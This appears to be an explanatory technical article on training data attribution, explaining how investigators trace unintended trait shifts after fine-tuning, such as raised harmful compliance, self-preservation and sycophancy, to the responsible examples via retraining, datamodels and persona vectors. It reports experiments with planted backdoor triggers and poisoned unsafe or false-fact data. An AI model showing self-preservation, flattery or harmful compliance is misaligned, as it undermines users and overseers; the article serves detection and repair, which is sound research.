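# Tracing an unintended trait shift to the fine-tuning examples that caused it

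## When fine-tuning changes a trait nobody meant to change

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model already trained on a very large body of text. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, teach a model medicine or customer service, or give it a particular manner. It often changes more than they intended. A model trained to cooperate may comply with harmful requests more often, and a model trained to claim sentience may put more weight on its own survival. Finding the examples that caused such a change is a problem in training data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's behavior.

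### How fine-tuning works

The commonest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts together with the responses the model should imitate. The model reads a prompt and part of the response and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's weights so that the token that really comes next becomes likelier. For prompts $x$ and responses $y$, training maximizes

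$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Every token contributes to this sum. Training on a correct, cheerful explanation of a tax form in bold type pushes the model toward the tax content, the tone and the formatting at once, and no term in the formula distinguishes what the developers wanted from the rest.

Preference training uses pairs. In the version that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, known as DPO, each example is a prompt with an accepted response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and training minimizes

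$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls when the accepted response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The model can therefore learn an unwanted trait from the difference between two responses that both look harmless. For example, if the accepted responses happen to be longer, the model learns to write longer responses.

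Both kinds of training often use low-rank adapters, or LoRA. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed freezing each original weight matrix $W_0$ and training only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W_0+BA$. On GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. The reduction matters because the most direct way to find out what a set of examples did is to retrain the model without them, which an investigator may have to do dozens of times.

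### What a trait panel measures

A trait panel is a fixed set of tests, each of which scores one trait of a model before and after fine-tuning. A collateral shift is a change in a trait that the developers did not mean to change.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) tests models for 24 traits, including power-seeking, sycophancy and care for the user, with at least 100 questions per trait. A language model given a written description of the trait scores each answer from 0 to 100. The team fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, then tested them for all 24. Cooperation training raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, averaged over the three models, and training on claims of sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. A developer would not guess either result from the training set. The unit for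 both increases is roughly one standard deviation of the scores across prompts, measured on a scale that stretches the two ends.

A good part of that 0.84 may have little to do with cooperation. Hunter and colleagues also trained on neutral datasets, built the same way but meant to teach nothing in particular, and traits still shifted. On Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the neutral data raised harmful compliance by 0.15, while runs aimed at other traits raised it by 0.56 on average. Across the panel, these common shifts were in the direction of the model as it was before its assistant training, so one plausible reading is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of that training. These figures can't simply be subtracted from 0.84, because 0.84 is an average over three models and each run used one random seed.

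*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models' preferences for particular animals. Those preferences rose, fell or briefly spiked during training on data with no preference in it, and the preferences that were strongest at the start fluctuated most. Researchers therefore need to compare a shift with the change produced by fine-tuning on neutral data before they search for the examples that caused it.

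Some shifts are too small to be worth tracing. In *Objective Matters* (2026), training on school mathematics slightly changed a Llama model's scores on traits such as narcissism, but at small and medium amounts of training most of the changes stayed within the margin of error. Kaplan (2026) estimated such margins in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He had every model answer every question twice to measure how much an unchanged model's answers vary, then calculated the smallest drift each test would detect 80% of the time. For a test of self-interest on Qwen3.5-9B, it was about 3 percentage points. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it ranged from 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. Refusals in that set fell from 87% to 79% after fine-tuning on sound medical advice, an 8-point drop that could be real or noise. A preliminary run also showed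 that averaging can hide changes, because an overall score across seven dimensions stayed the same while two of the dimensions moved.

Even a large, well-measured shift doesn't show which examples caused it. The panel compares the model before and after fine-tuning, and its calculation doesn't include the thousands of fine-tuning examples.

### The question about cause

What an investigator wants to know is this: how would the trait score differ if a given set of examples had been absent, or had carried different responses? Call the training set $D$, the suspected examples $S$, the training procedure $A$ and the trait score $T$. The effect of the examples' presence is

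$$\Delta_{\text{absent}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[T(A(D))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[T(A(D\setminus S))\big].$$

To measure the effect of changing the responses in $S$, $D\setminus S$ is replaced with a dataset that keeps the prompts of $S$ but pairs them with different responses. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over repeated runs, which is needed because the random seed alone can noticeably change how much an example matters, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out.

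Deleting examples and swapping their responses can give different results, because deletion also removes the prompts and usually shortens training, while swapping changes only what the model imitates. Kaplan used swapping to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B on the same 6,000 medical questions, once with correct answers and once with subtly harmful ones. When the models were tested without writing out their reasoning first, the one trained on harmful answers gave the aligned reply to self-interest questions 43 percentage points less often than the one trained on correct answers. The questions and the amount of training were the same, so the difference in training answers caused the gap.

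Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that many disagreements between attribution methods arise because the methods estimate different quantities. They say an example's influence is undefined until someone specifies which behavior to measure, what to do to the example, and how to train afterwards. They tested this on a simple image classifier, where they could compute influence almost exactly. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight, and more accurate calculation would not have removed the difference.

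### A hundred examples, any twenty of which are enough

A set of examples is *necessary* for a shift if the shift doesn't appear without it. A set is *sufficient* if it produces the shift when nothing else in the data teaches the trait. People tend not to distinguish the two when they talk about "the examples that caused it".

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 examples, 100 of which teach flattery. Any 20 of those 100 are enough to teach the model the trait fully, but with fewer than 20 it doesn't learn the trait at all.

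| Flattering examples removed | Left in the data | Shift toward flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | full |
| 30 | 70 | full |
| 80 | 20 | full |
| 81 | 19 | none |
| 100 | 0 | none |

If a hundred fine-tuning examples together cause a trait shift, and any 20 of them are sufficient to cause all of it, then removing any single example has no effect. Adding up the effects of removing each example separately therefore gives zero and misses the shift entirely. A necessary set, meaning one whose removal prevents the shift, must contain at least 81 examples, because removing fewer leaves at least 20.

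Suppose an attribution score identifies 70 of the 100 responsible examples and flags no others. An investigator removes those 70 and retrains, but the model flatters as much as before. The score was right about every example it flagged and only missed the other 30. From the retraining result, though, she could easily conclude that it was worthless.

Real data have some of this redundancy. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) examines training records that have near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. The model reproduces these records more closely than unique ones, but including any one of them makes less difference to how well the model handles it, because the model learns much the same thing from the copies. Hammoudeh and Lowd report from earlier work that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Adding up individual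 scores is still the usual shortcut, and it can be useful. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed 1,700 groups of examples from each of several datasets. The summed estimates were usually too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order. The models were simple linear classifiers, however, and the paper gives counterexamples showing that the pattern need not hold in general.

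The sharp threshold in the table is also a simplification. With reasoning off, the drift in Kaplan's models grew steadily with the share of harmful answers, from about 5 points when a quarter were harmful to 15 at half, 30 at three quarters and 43 when all were. Removing some of the harmful answers should therefore undo part of the drift.

In the flattery case the cause is *concentrated*. It lies in 100 of the 10,000 examples, so an investigator who finds them all can delete them and keep 99% of the data. A cause is *diffuse* when it lies in features spread over so much of the data that many different subsets would produce the shift. If 6,000 of the 10,000 examples carried some trace of flattery, and any 20 of them were still enough to produce the shift, the investigator would have to remove at least 5,981 examples to eliminate it, which is most of the fine-tuning data. Both cases involve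 redundancy, so the investigator can't tell them apart by seeing a small removal fail. They differ in the size of the smallest set whose removal works.

If unrelated slices of the data each produce the shift, that is a better clue that the cause is diffuse. Rosser and Lee got this result with OLMo 3, an open model whose training data are public. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone still brought out a habit of presenting both sides of an issue.

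### Looking for the cause

Researchers have three main methods for tracing a trait shift to training examples. The one that takes the least compute uses activations, the numbers a model computes at an internal layer as it reads or writes. Researchers find a direction in the activations along which the trait grows stronger, then score each training example by how far its response lies in that direction. The second method, influence functions, estimates how a measured behavior would change if an example counted slightly more in training. It uses gradients, which describe how each example pushes on the model's weights. The third method is to retrain on part of the data and run the trait test again, which tests causation directly but requires a training run every time.

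Any more elaborate method needs to have an advantage over a much simpler one, which is to give an LLM judge each training example with a description of the trait and ask how strongly the example shows it. Rosser and Lee tested this on a mix of 6,000 ordinary conversations and 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice. Training on such advice makes a model misbehave well beyond finance, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The 6,000 examples that the judge scored highest included 97.3% of the risky advice.

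All of these scores face three separate questions, and success on one doesn't carry over to the others.

*Does the score pick out examples that display the trait?* This is the easiest question to check, because an experimenter can plant bad examples and count how many the score picks out. Superficial matches also cause the most errors here. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concept Influence* that ordinary influence functions, given a single test answer, tend to return training examples that share its words.

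*Does it pick out examples that cause the trait?* An example can display flattery without changing the model, like any one of the hundred above, or cause a shift without displaying the trait. Hunter and colleagues screened their training questions for answers that expressed several unintended traits, and cooperation training still raised harmful compliance, so a judge looking for harmful compliance in those 50 examples would probably have found very little. High scores can also reflect something unrelated to the trait. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behavior during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards on its own attempts, and then ranked training steps by the size of their gradients. That ranking uses no information about the behavior, yet it found the responsible steps at more than four times the chance rate and matched or beat the best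 targeted method in two of three runs.

Retraining a model without the suspect examples is the real test of whether they caused the trait. Li and colleagues ran this test on a model with a planted trigger that made it give wrong answers 81% of the time. After they removed the 10% of the training data that their best method scored highest and retrained the model, the trigger worked about 5% of the time.

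Finding more of the bad examples doesn't guarantee a better repair of the model. In the mixture that Rosser and Lee built, an influence-function method found 71% of the bad advice and an activation-based method found 68%. After removal and retraining, the model still misbehaved in 12% of its answers with the influence-function method, 6% with the activation-based method, and 14% when examples were removed at random. The repair evidently also depends on which bad examples are removed and which good ones are removed with them.

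An incomplete repair can also look complete. With reasoning on, Kaplan's fully harmful fine-tune drifted 12 points toward self-interest, while the version with a quarter of its harmful answers replaced by correct ones showed no detectable drift. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have concluded that the problem was fixed. With reasoning off, the partly corrected model was still 30 points worse than the one trained on correct advice.

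## Retraining without the suspected examples

An attribution score predicts the result of a training run that nobody has carried out. Retraining tests that prediction, so researchers treat it as the standard for judging scores that take less compute. But a badly designed retraining experiment can be as misleading as a bad score.

### Checking that there is a shift to explain

A panel that tests many traits will flag some by chance. Suppose it covers 24 traits and flags any change that would occur by chance 5% of the time. If fine-tuning changed nothing and the tests were independent, the panel would still flag at least one trait in 71% of cases. Retesting the flagged traits on fresh prompts takes little compute and helps rule out these false positives. The measured shifts will usually shrink somewhat on the retest, even when they are real, because traits are more likely to be flagged when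 chance exaggerates their shifts.

To check whether a result is peculiar to one training run, the investigator has to fine-tune again with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the order of the examples. Testing the same model on new prompts can't show this. Nautiyal trained the same behavior into a model three times, changing only the seed, and measured the behavior's strength over 20 test prompts as 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. Anyone who compared the 1.0 run with a retrained model scoring 0.4 would attribute more than half of the behavior to the deleted examples, even though changing the seed alone can produce that difference. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts add randomness, so results may vary less with supervised fine-tuning.

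Averaging over seeds helps, but it can hide the effects of some training examples. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) found examples that drastically change how results are spread across runs without necessarily changing the mean.

### Leaving out one example

In the simplest design, called leave-one-out, researchers train the model once on all the examples and then once more without each example. For 10,000 examples that means 10,001 runs per seed, so researchers only do it for samples of small datasets. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a test on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, and 1,024 training passages. It removed 50 passages one at a time and repeated everything with 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed used the same starting weights and data order, and the batch that lost a passage was left one passage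 smaller. The measured effects had a rank correlation (where 1 means identical order) of 0.40 with the scores from the paper's own gradient-based method and 0.36 with those from an older one.

In the earlier flattery case, any 20 of the 100 examples are enough to cause the shift, so leave-one-out retraining would find no effect for any single example. Using more seeds would only make the estimate of zero more precise.

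### Removing a group

Removing the suspected examples as a group takes far fewer runs than removing them one at a time. The investigator trains on the full data, on the data without the suspected examples, and on the data without an equally large random group. With five seeds each, that makes 15 runs. If removing the suspected examples reduces the shift and removing the random group doesn't, the shift depends on at least some of the suspected examples, though many of them may not contribute to it.

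If the shift persists after retraining, the suspected examples may not have caused it, or other examples in the remaining data may also be causing it, as in the flattery case. A poor ranking can also make a shift caused by a few examples look as if many caused it. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes a classifier get a particular test image wrong. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. For a fifth of the test images they tried, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough. The best competing method had to remove more than 600 to get the same fraction wrong. An investigator who removed 100 images using the competing method would often have seen no change and might have concluded that no small set was responsible.

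The random group controls for training length, because deleting data usually shortens training too. In a larger experiment, *LoRIF* removed the 10% of passages that its method scored highest for a given test text, and the model's perplexity on that text (a measure of how badly it predicts the words) rose by 7.9. Removing the lowest-scoring 10%, which shortens training by the same number of steps, lowered perplexity by 2.7. The ranking clearly matters, but without a random 10% removal we can't tell how much of the 7.9 rise comes from shorter training.

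This confusion is a particular danger with trait shifts, because less fine-tuning may undo less of a model's assistant training, whichever examples go. The effect to report is therefore

$$\overline{T}(\text{without random group})-\overline{T}(\text{without suspects}),$$

where each bar is an average over seeds. It's best to draw several random groups, because one draw can be unlucky, and to match them to the suspects in length as well as number. A hundred long conversations contain many more training tokens than a hundred short ones.

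The number of seeds needed depends on how much the runs vary. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 5-point effect could easily be noise. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about eight seeds on each side. Using the same seeds and data order on both sides can reduce the number of seeds needed.

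The variation due to the random seed differs greatly between tasks. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models on many random subsets of the training data and compared the variance due to the seed with the variance due to the choice of data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the seed variance was 3.4 times as large as the data variance. For two language tasks, one using BERT and the other GPT-2, it was 0.19 and 0.39 times as large.

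### Training on the suspects

An investigator can also train on the suspected examples alone, instead of removing them, to test whether they are sufficient to cause the trait. This takes one run per seed, plus an equal number of runs on random groups of the same size. If the trait depends on two kinds of example and the suspects include only one, it won't appear. The test can also produce a shift that the suspects didn't cause in the original mixture, because 100 flattering examples may have a stronger effect alone than when mixed among 10,000.

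Adding the suspected examples back to clean data keeps the mixture realistic. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 ordinary conversations, with and without a few dozen unsafe ones. Adding 66 unsafe examples from one source raised the share of answers that an LLM judge gave the worst harmfulness rating from 62% to 86%. Adding 70 from another source raised it only from 56% to 60% on prompts like those in that source. In a real investigation, clean data is hard to get. If the "clean" set still contains 30 flattering examples that nobody has noticed, it produces the full shift by itself, and adding the suspects back changes nothing.

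An investigator learns most by running both tests: retraining without the suspected examples and training on them alone. The investigator who found 70 of the 100 flattering examples saw no improvement after removing them. If she then trains on those 70 alone and the model flatters, she learns that her score found real causes and that the remaining data contain more of them. She could not have learned this from the removal test alone.

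### Halving the data

An investigator with no suspects can split the data in two, train on each half, keep the half that produces the shift and repeat. If one example out of 10,000 is responsible, the investigator will find it in 14 rounds, or 28 training runs. Programmers use a more general version called delta debugging to shrink an input that crashes a program. If neither half causes the crash, delta debugging divides the input into smaller pieces and tries leaving each one out. *DDOR* (2026) applies this method to prompts that a model wrongly refuses, cutting each prompt down until removing any one remaining piece ends the refusal.

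On the flattery data, the first split leaves about 50 flattering examples in each half, and both halves produce the trait. The quarters, with about 25 each, also produce it, but the eighths, with only 12 or 13, don't. Delta debugging would then trim the data piece by piece until exactly 20 flattering examples remained. Those 20 are enough to produce the trait, but deleting them from the full dataset would leave 80, and the shift would be just as strong. Halving finds one sufficient set but doesn't show how many others there are.

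If the trait requires two sets of examples together and a split separates them, neither half produces the trait, and the search has to fall back on many smaller removals. Random variation is also more damaging in this search than in a single comparison, because one wrong verdict sends all later rounds into the wrong half. If each verdict is right 90% of the time, a search of 14 rounds succeeds only 23% of the time.

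### Fitting a regression to many runs

Ilyas and colleagues avoid choosing suspects by training on a great many random subsets. They then fit a linear regression, which they call a datamodel, to predict the result from the list of examples that were present:

$$\hat T(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i.$$

Each weight $\theta_i$ estimates how much example $i$ adds to the result. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, on the assumption that only a few examples matter for any one test. Every test can use the same runs, so testing 24 traits takes no more training than testing one.

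For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the data, and used the results to fit datamodels, which predict a classifier's output from the examples in its training set. For new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the real results. The datamodels also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, with a correlation of 0.96, which is more useful to an investigator. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train. If a fine-tuning run takes an hour, 300,000 of them would occupy one machine for 34 years. A developer can use far fewer runs by treating whole source datasets as the units. With 20 sources there are only 21 numbers to estimate, one for each source and a constant, but the results can then identify only a source, not individual examples.

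The causes a datamodel can find depend on the size of the subsets. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If every subset contains plenty of similar photographs, the classifier always gets this one right, and the regression gives none of them any weight. Similarly, in the flattery data, random halves contain about 50 flattering examples and practically never fewer than the 20 needed to cause flattery, so every model flatters and every weight is zero. Subsets of 20% contain 20 on average, so slightly more than half of the models flatter, and the regression can pick out all 100 examples. With subsets of 10%, only about one model in 500 flatters. An investigator doesn't know the threshold in advance, so she has to try several sizes.

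Even with the right size, a linear model has no term for redundancy or interaction between examples. If fitted to the 20% subsets, it would wrongly predict that deleting 30 flattering examples from the full data weakens the trait.

### The linear datamodeling score

The same kind of experiment can grade any attribution method. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, all of one size, and retrain a model on each. They predict each result by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset, and then compare the two lists:

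$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{T(A(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 retrained models. Random variation between runs lowers the score, however good the method is. Vary and colleagues show that, for ordinary correlation, the measured value is the true one divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of seed variance to data variance and $R$ is the number of seeds per subset. With the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.4, a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score 0.24 with one seed and 0.39 with five. To correct for this, they run two seeds per subset and estimate the seed variance from the differences. This reproduced the usual five-seed scores with two to five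 times fewer retrainings.

Attribution methods score low on fine-tuned language models. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested methods on a small Qwen model and four instruction datasets. The best gradient-based method averaged 0.18. Their own method, trained on the results of 10,000 fine-tuning runs, reached 0.26. On the safety dataset, a simple comparison of word frequencies scored 0.25, close to the best gradient-based method's 0.27.

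LDS can also miss the kind of cause an investigator is looking for. If the subsets are random halves, the flattery shift is the same in all of them, so the score compares the method's predictions with noise.

A check called tail-patch takes less compute because it skips the retraining. Researchers give the finished model one more training step on the highest-scoring examples and measure how much more likely a given text becomes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) includes a random control for this test, and random examples had the smallest effect in every comparison. The paper checked only four texts by full retraining. In *LoRIF*, tail-patch results followed LDS closely on GPT-2 small, except for a method based on the similarity of activations. But tail-patch only measures the effect of adding examples, so the 70 flattering examples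 might well pass it even though deleting them changes nothing.

### Benchmarks with planted examples

Even a few hundred retrainings are too many for large models, so Jiao and colleagues built DATE-LM to test attribution methods on practical tasks: selecting useful training data, finding unsafe examples hidden among ordinary ones, and tracing a model's factual answers to the examples that taught them. No method was best at every task, and the gradient-based methods were generally no better than random selection at choosing data for fine-tuning.

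In the safety task, fewer than 100 unsafe examples are hidden among 10,000 conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, ranking the examples by activation similarity identified the unsafe ones with an average precision of 0.99 out of 1. This fell to 0.59 when Jiao and colleagues added about 100 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request, which look like the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behavior. The average precision of LESS, a gradient-based method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37. Wildguard, a language model trained to recognize harmful text, barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82.

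For the factual task, Jiao and colleagues planted false answers, such as Google in place of Microsoft. They removed the ten highest-scoring examples for each planted falsehood and retrained. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Planted examples found in the top 50 | False answers after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | 31% | 27% |
| Similarity of activations | 63% | 20% |
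| Similarity of gradients | 63% | 1% |
| LESS | 49% | 23% |

Two methods found the same share of planted examples, but retraining without the examples picked by one almost eliminated the false answers, while the other left them in a fifth of cases. On another model, Pythia-1B, false answers remained in 13% of cases with both methods. On an older set of factual questions, LESS found 4% of the examples labeled as support and word overlap found 87%. Yet removing the top ten examples from LESS reduced correct answers to 29%, compared with 39% for word overlap. The examples that state a fact are evidently not always the ones a model depends on to answer questions about it.

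These repairs would be easier to trust if the published comparisons included a control that removed random examples. In the safety tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave the worst kind of answer to 60% of one set of harmful prompts. That rate rose to 74% after 30 examples chosen by similarity of activations were removed, even though nearly all of them were truly unsafe. On another set, removal guided by LESS lowered the rate from 41% to 23%, well below the 32% of a model that had never seen the unsafe examples. The results are averaged over repeated answers, not repeated training runs, so the most likely explanation is that chance differences between runs are as large as many of the effects.

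In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of redundancy by teaching Qwen3.5-4B invented facts and varying the number of documents that stated each one. With one document per fact, TRAK, a gradient-based method (Park and colleagues), ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents were among its top 50. For EK-FAC, a common form of influence function, the same change reduced the figure from 70% to 45%. Some of this failure is avoidable, because the methods averaged over whole documents when only a few words carried the fact. Using only the highest-scoring words and a different loss function raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

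### When only the final model is available

An outside researcher may have a model's weights and its training data but no way to repeat the original training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose *further training* as a substitute. Starting from the final weights, the researcher trains a little longer on all the data and, separately, on all the data except example $i$. The score of the example is the average difference:

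$$a_i=\mathbb{E}\big[T(\text{continued without } i)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[T(\text{continued on everything})\big].$$

The second term is necessary because most models are still changing when their developers stop training, so extra training would alter the result anyway. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 seeds, but found that 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit.

They then compared gradient-based scores with these measurements. Simple gradient products matched the measurements well after a little further training, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were more consistent, but never matched as closely as gradient products did at their best. Agreement was much lower for images and text than for small tables of numbers.

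Unlike retraining, further training measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example now, which may differ from what the example contributed originally. A model that has learned to flatter may keep flattering even if its next few hundred training steps contain no flattery. Redundancy also remains a problem, because Wei and colleagues tested only single examples and left groups to later work.

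## Persona vectors and the scoring of single examples

Scoring activations is a quick way to list suspect examples, which retraining can then test. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure that most later work follows. They call trait directions "persona vectors" and used them both to score fine-tuning data and to keep a model from learning a trait.

### Building a trait direction

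Researchers start from a written description of the trait. They prepare two opposing system prompts, for example one that tells the model to flatter the user and one that tells it to be candid, along with ordinary questions that leave room for either. The model answers the questions under both prompts. For each answer, the researchers take the activations at one layer and average them over the answer's tokens, which gives one vector per answer. The trait direction is the difference between the averages of the two groups:

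$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x).$$

Here $D^+$ holds the answers that show the trait, $D^-$ holds those that don't, and $h(x)$ is the averaged activation for answer $x$.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as the topics of the questions, but not other features that accompany the trait. If the flattering answers are also longer and full of exclamation marks, the direction will partly point toward long, excited text. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reduced this problem by having the model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The response is identical, so any difference comes from the description of the speaker. Even so, the persona directions shared about 18% of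 their span with directions built the same way for writing style, compared with about 0.2% for random directions.

A direction also needs to be tested, usually by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the trait gets stronger. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports this test for 53 traits. In Qwen3-8B, the strongest steering raised the judge's scores for general traits such as sarcasm by an average of 21 points out of 100. The gain was under 4 points for traits such as resourcefulness in carrying out tasks, because the model already showed them strongly. This matters for tracing an unintended shift, which may well be the loss of a good trait. Steering upward can't confirm a direction for a trait that is already near its maximum, so the investigator would have to steer downward.

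The recipe can fail at the first step. The open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil", which left $D^+$ empty. Zeng and colleagues had to extract the direction from a fine-tuned variant and transfer it to the original model.

Persona vectors extracted from one checkpoint often work on another, even when the two come from quite different stages of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used vectors from early checkpoints of the Apertus-8B model to steer the finished assistant. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked, but those for evil had almost no effect if they were extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens. An investigator can therefore usually extract a vector before fine-tuning and use it to score the data before training on it, but she should check that the vector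 works on the model she cares about.

### From a direction to a score

The simplest score is the raw projection. The model reads a training prompt $x$ with its response $y$, and the score is the dot product of the trait direction with the averaged activations, $v\cdot a(x,y)$. The projection difference subtracts the same quantity for the response $y'$ that the model itself writes to that prompt before fine-tuning:

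$$\text{score}(x,y)=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big].$$

Suppose the activations have only two dimensions and the trait direction is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has length 1.

| | Training response | Model's own response | Raw projection | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Example B | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 7.0 | 0 |

For A, the raw projection is $0.6\times3+0.8\times1=2.6$. The model's own response projects to 1.4, so the difference is 1.2. B has by far the higher raw projection, but the model already writes that response, so training on it would change the model little. A prompt asking for a villain's monologue could produce an example like B, because both the training text and the model's own response would be villainous.

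The subtraction takes more computation because the model has to write a response to every training prompt. Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference is a rough approximation to an influence function, and they also timed the scores on 1,000 examples. Raw projection took 57 seconds, projection difference 142 seconds and influence functions 1,161 seconds. At those rates, 100,000 examples would take about 1.6, 4 and 32 hours. If the model samples its response at random, the score also includes some noise, because another sample would give a slightly different score. For preference pairs, the rejected response can replace the model's own, which avoids the extra generation.

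Researchers score a whole dataset by averaging the scores of its examples. This average can hide the fact that a few examples caused the shift. In the flattery data from earlier, 100 of 10,000 examples teach the trait. If each of those scores 1.2 and the rest score 0, the dataset's average is 0.012. A dataset in which every example scores 0.012 has the same average, but deleting its top 100 examples would change almost nothing. An investigator should therefore also look at the spread of the scores.

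### Removing the high scorers

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining. They built four datasets from misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics with mistakes, with half of each dataset sound and half bad. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on these mixtures, ranked the examples with several methods, and retrained without the highest-scoring ones. An LLM judge scored the resulting models for evil and sycophancy.

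Removing the highest-ranked examples generally lowered the trait a good deal, and training on them alone raised it. On insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the highest-ranked fraction gave scores around ten times as high. So the rankings identify some real causes. Both projection methods worked well on medical advice and opinions, where the bad examples resemble the behavior in the test. On the faulty mathematics, raw projection sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Projection difference could do better, but it was less reliable than influence functions.

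This failure makes sense because a wrong sum doesn't read as evil. A model processing one is unlikely to produce activations along an "evil" direction, even if training on thousands of wrong sums makes its behavior more malicious. The failure also limits the method's usefulness, because an LLM judge can already find bad examples that look like the bad behavior. In the financial-advice mixture of Rosser and Lee, the judge found more of them than the activation-based method did.

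The datasets were also much easier than real ones, because half the examples in every mixture were bad. For a more realistic test, Kowal and colleagues used OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. It also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples with the lowest raw projections, the model still scored 67 on MTBench, but its evil score rose only to 0.8.

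That repair is useful and takes little compute, but it is weak evidence about which examples caused the shift. The evil score rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from training on only a twentieth of it. The effect is also under 2 points on a 100-point scale. Raw projection worked better than projection difference here, although the subtraction is supposed to make the score more informative. This may be because the starting model had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so its own responses were a poor baseline.

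Chen and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned models on high-scoring samples from real chat data. These models acquired more of the trait than models trained on random samples, even after an LLM judge had removed the samples that openly displayed it. Activation scores can therefore help find trait-inducing samples that a judge misses in ordinary data. But the experiment tested only whether the high-scoring samples were sufficient to induce the trait, so it doesn't show whether deleting them from the full collection would prevent the shift.

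### Predicting what a whole dataset will do

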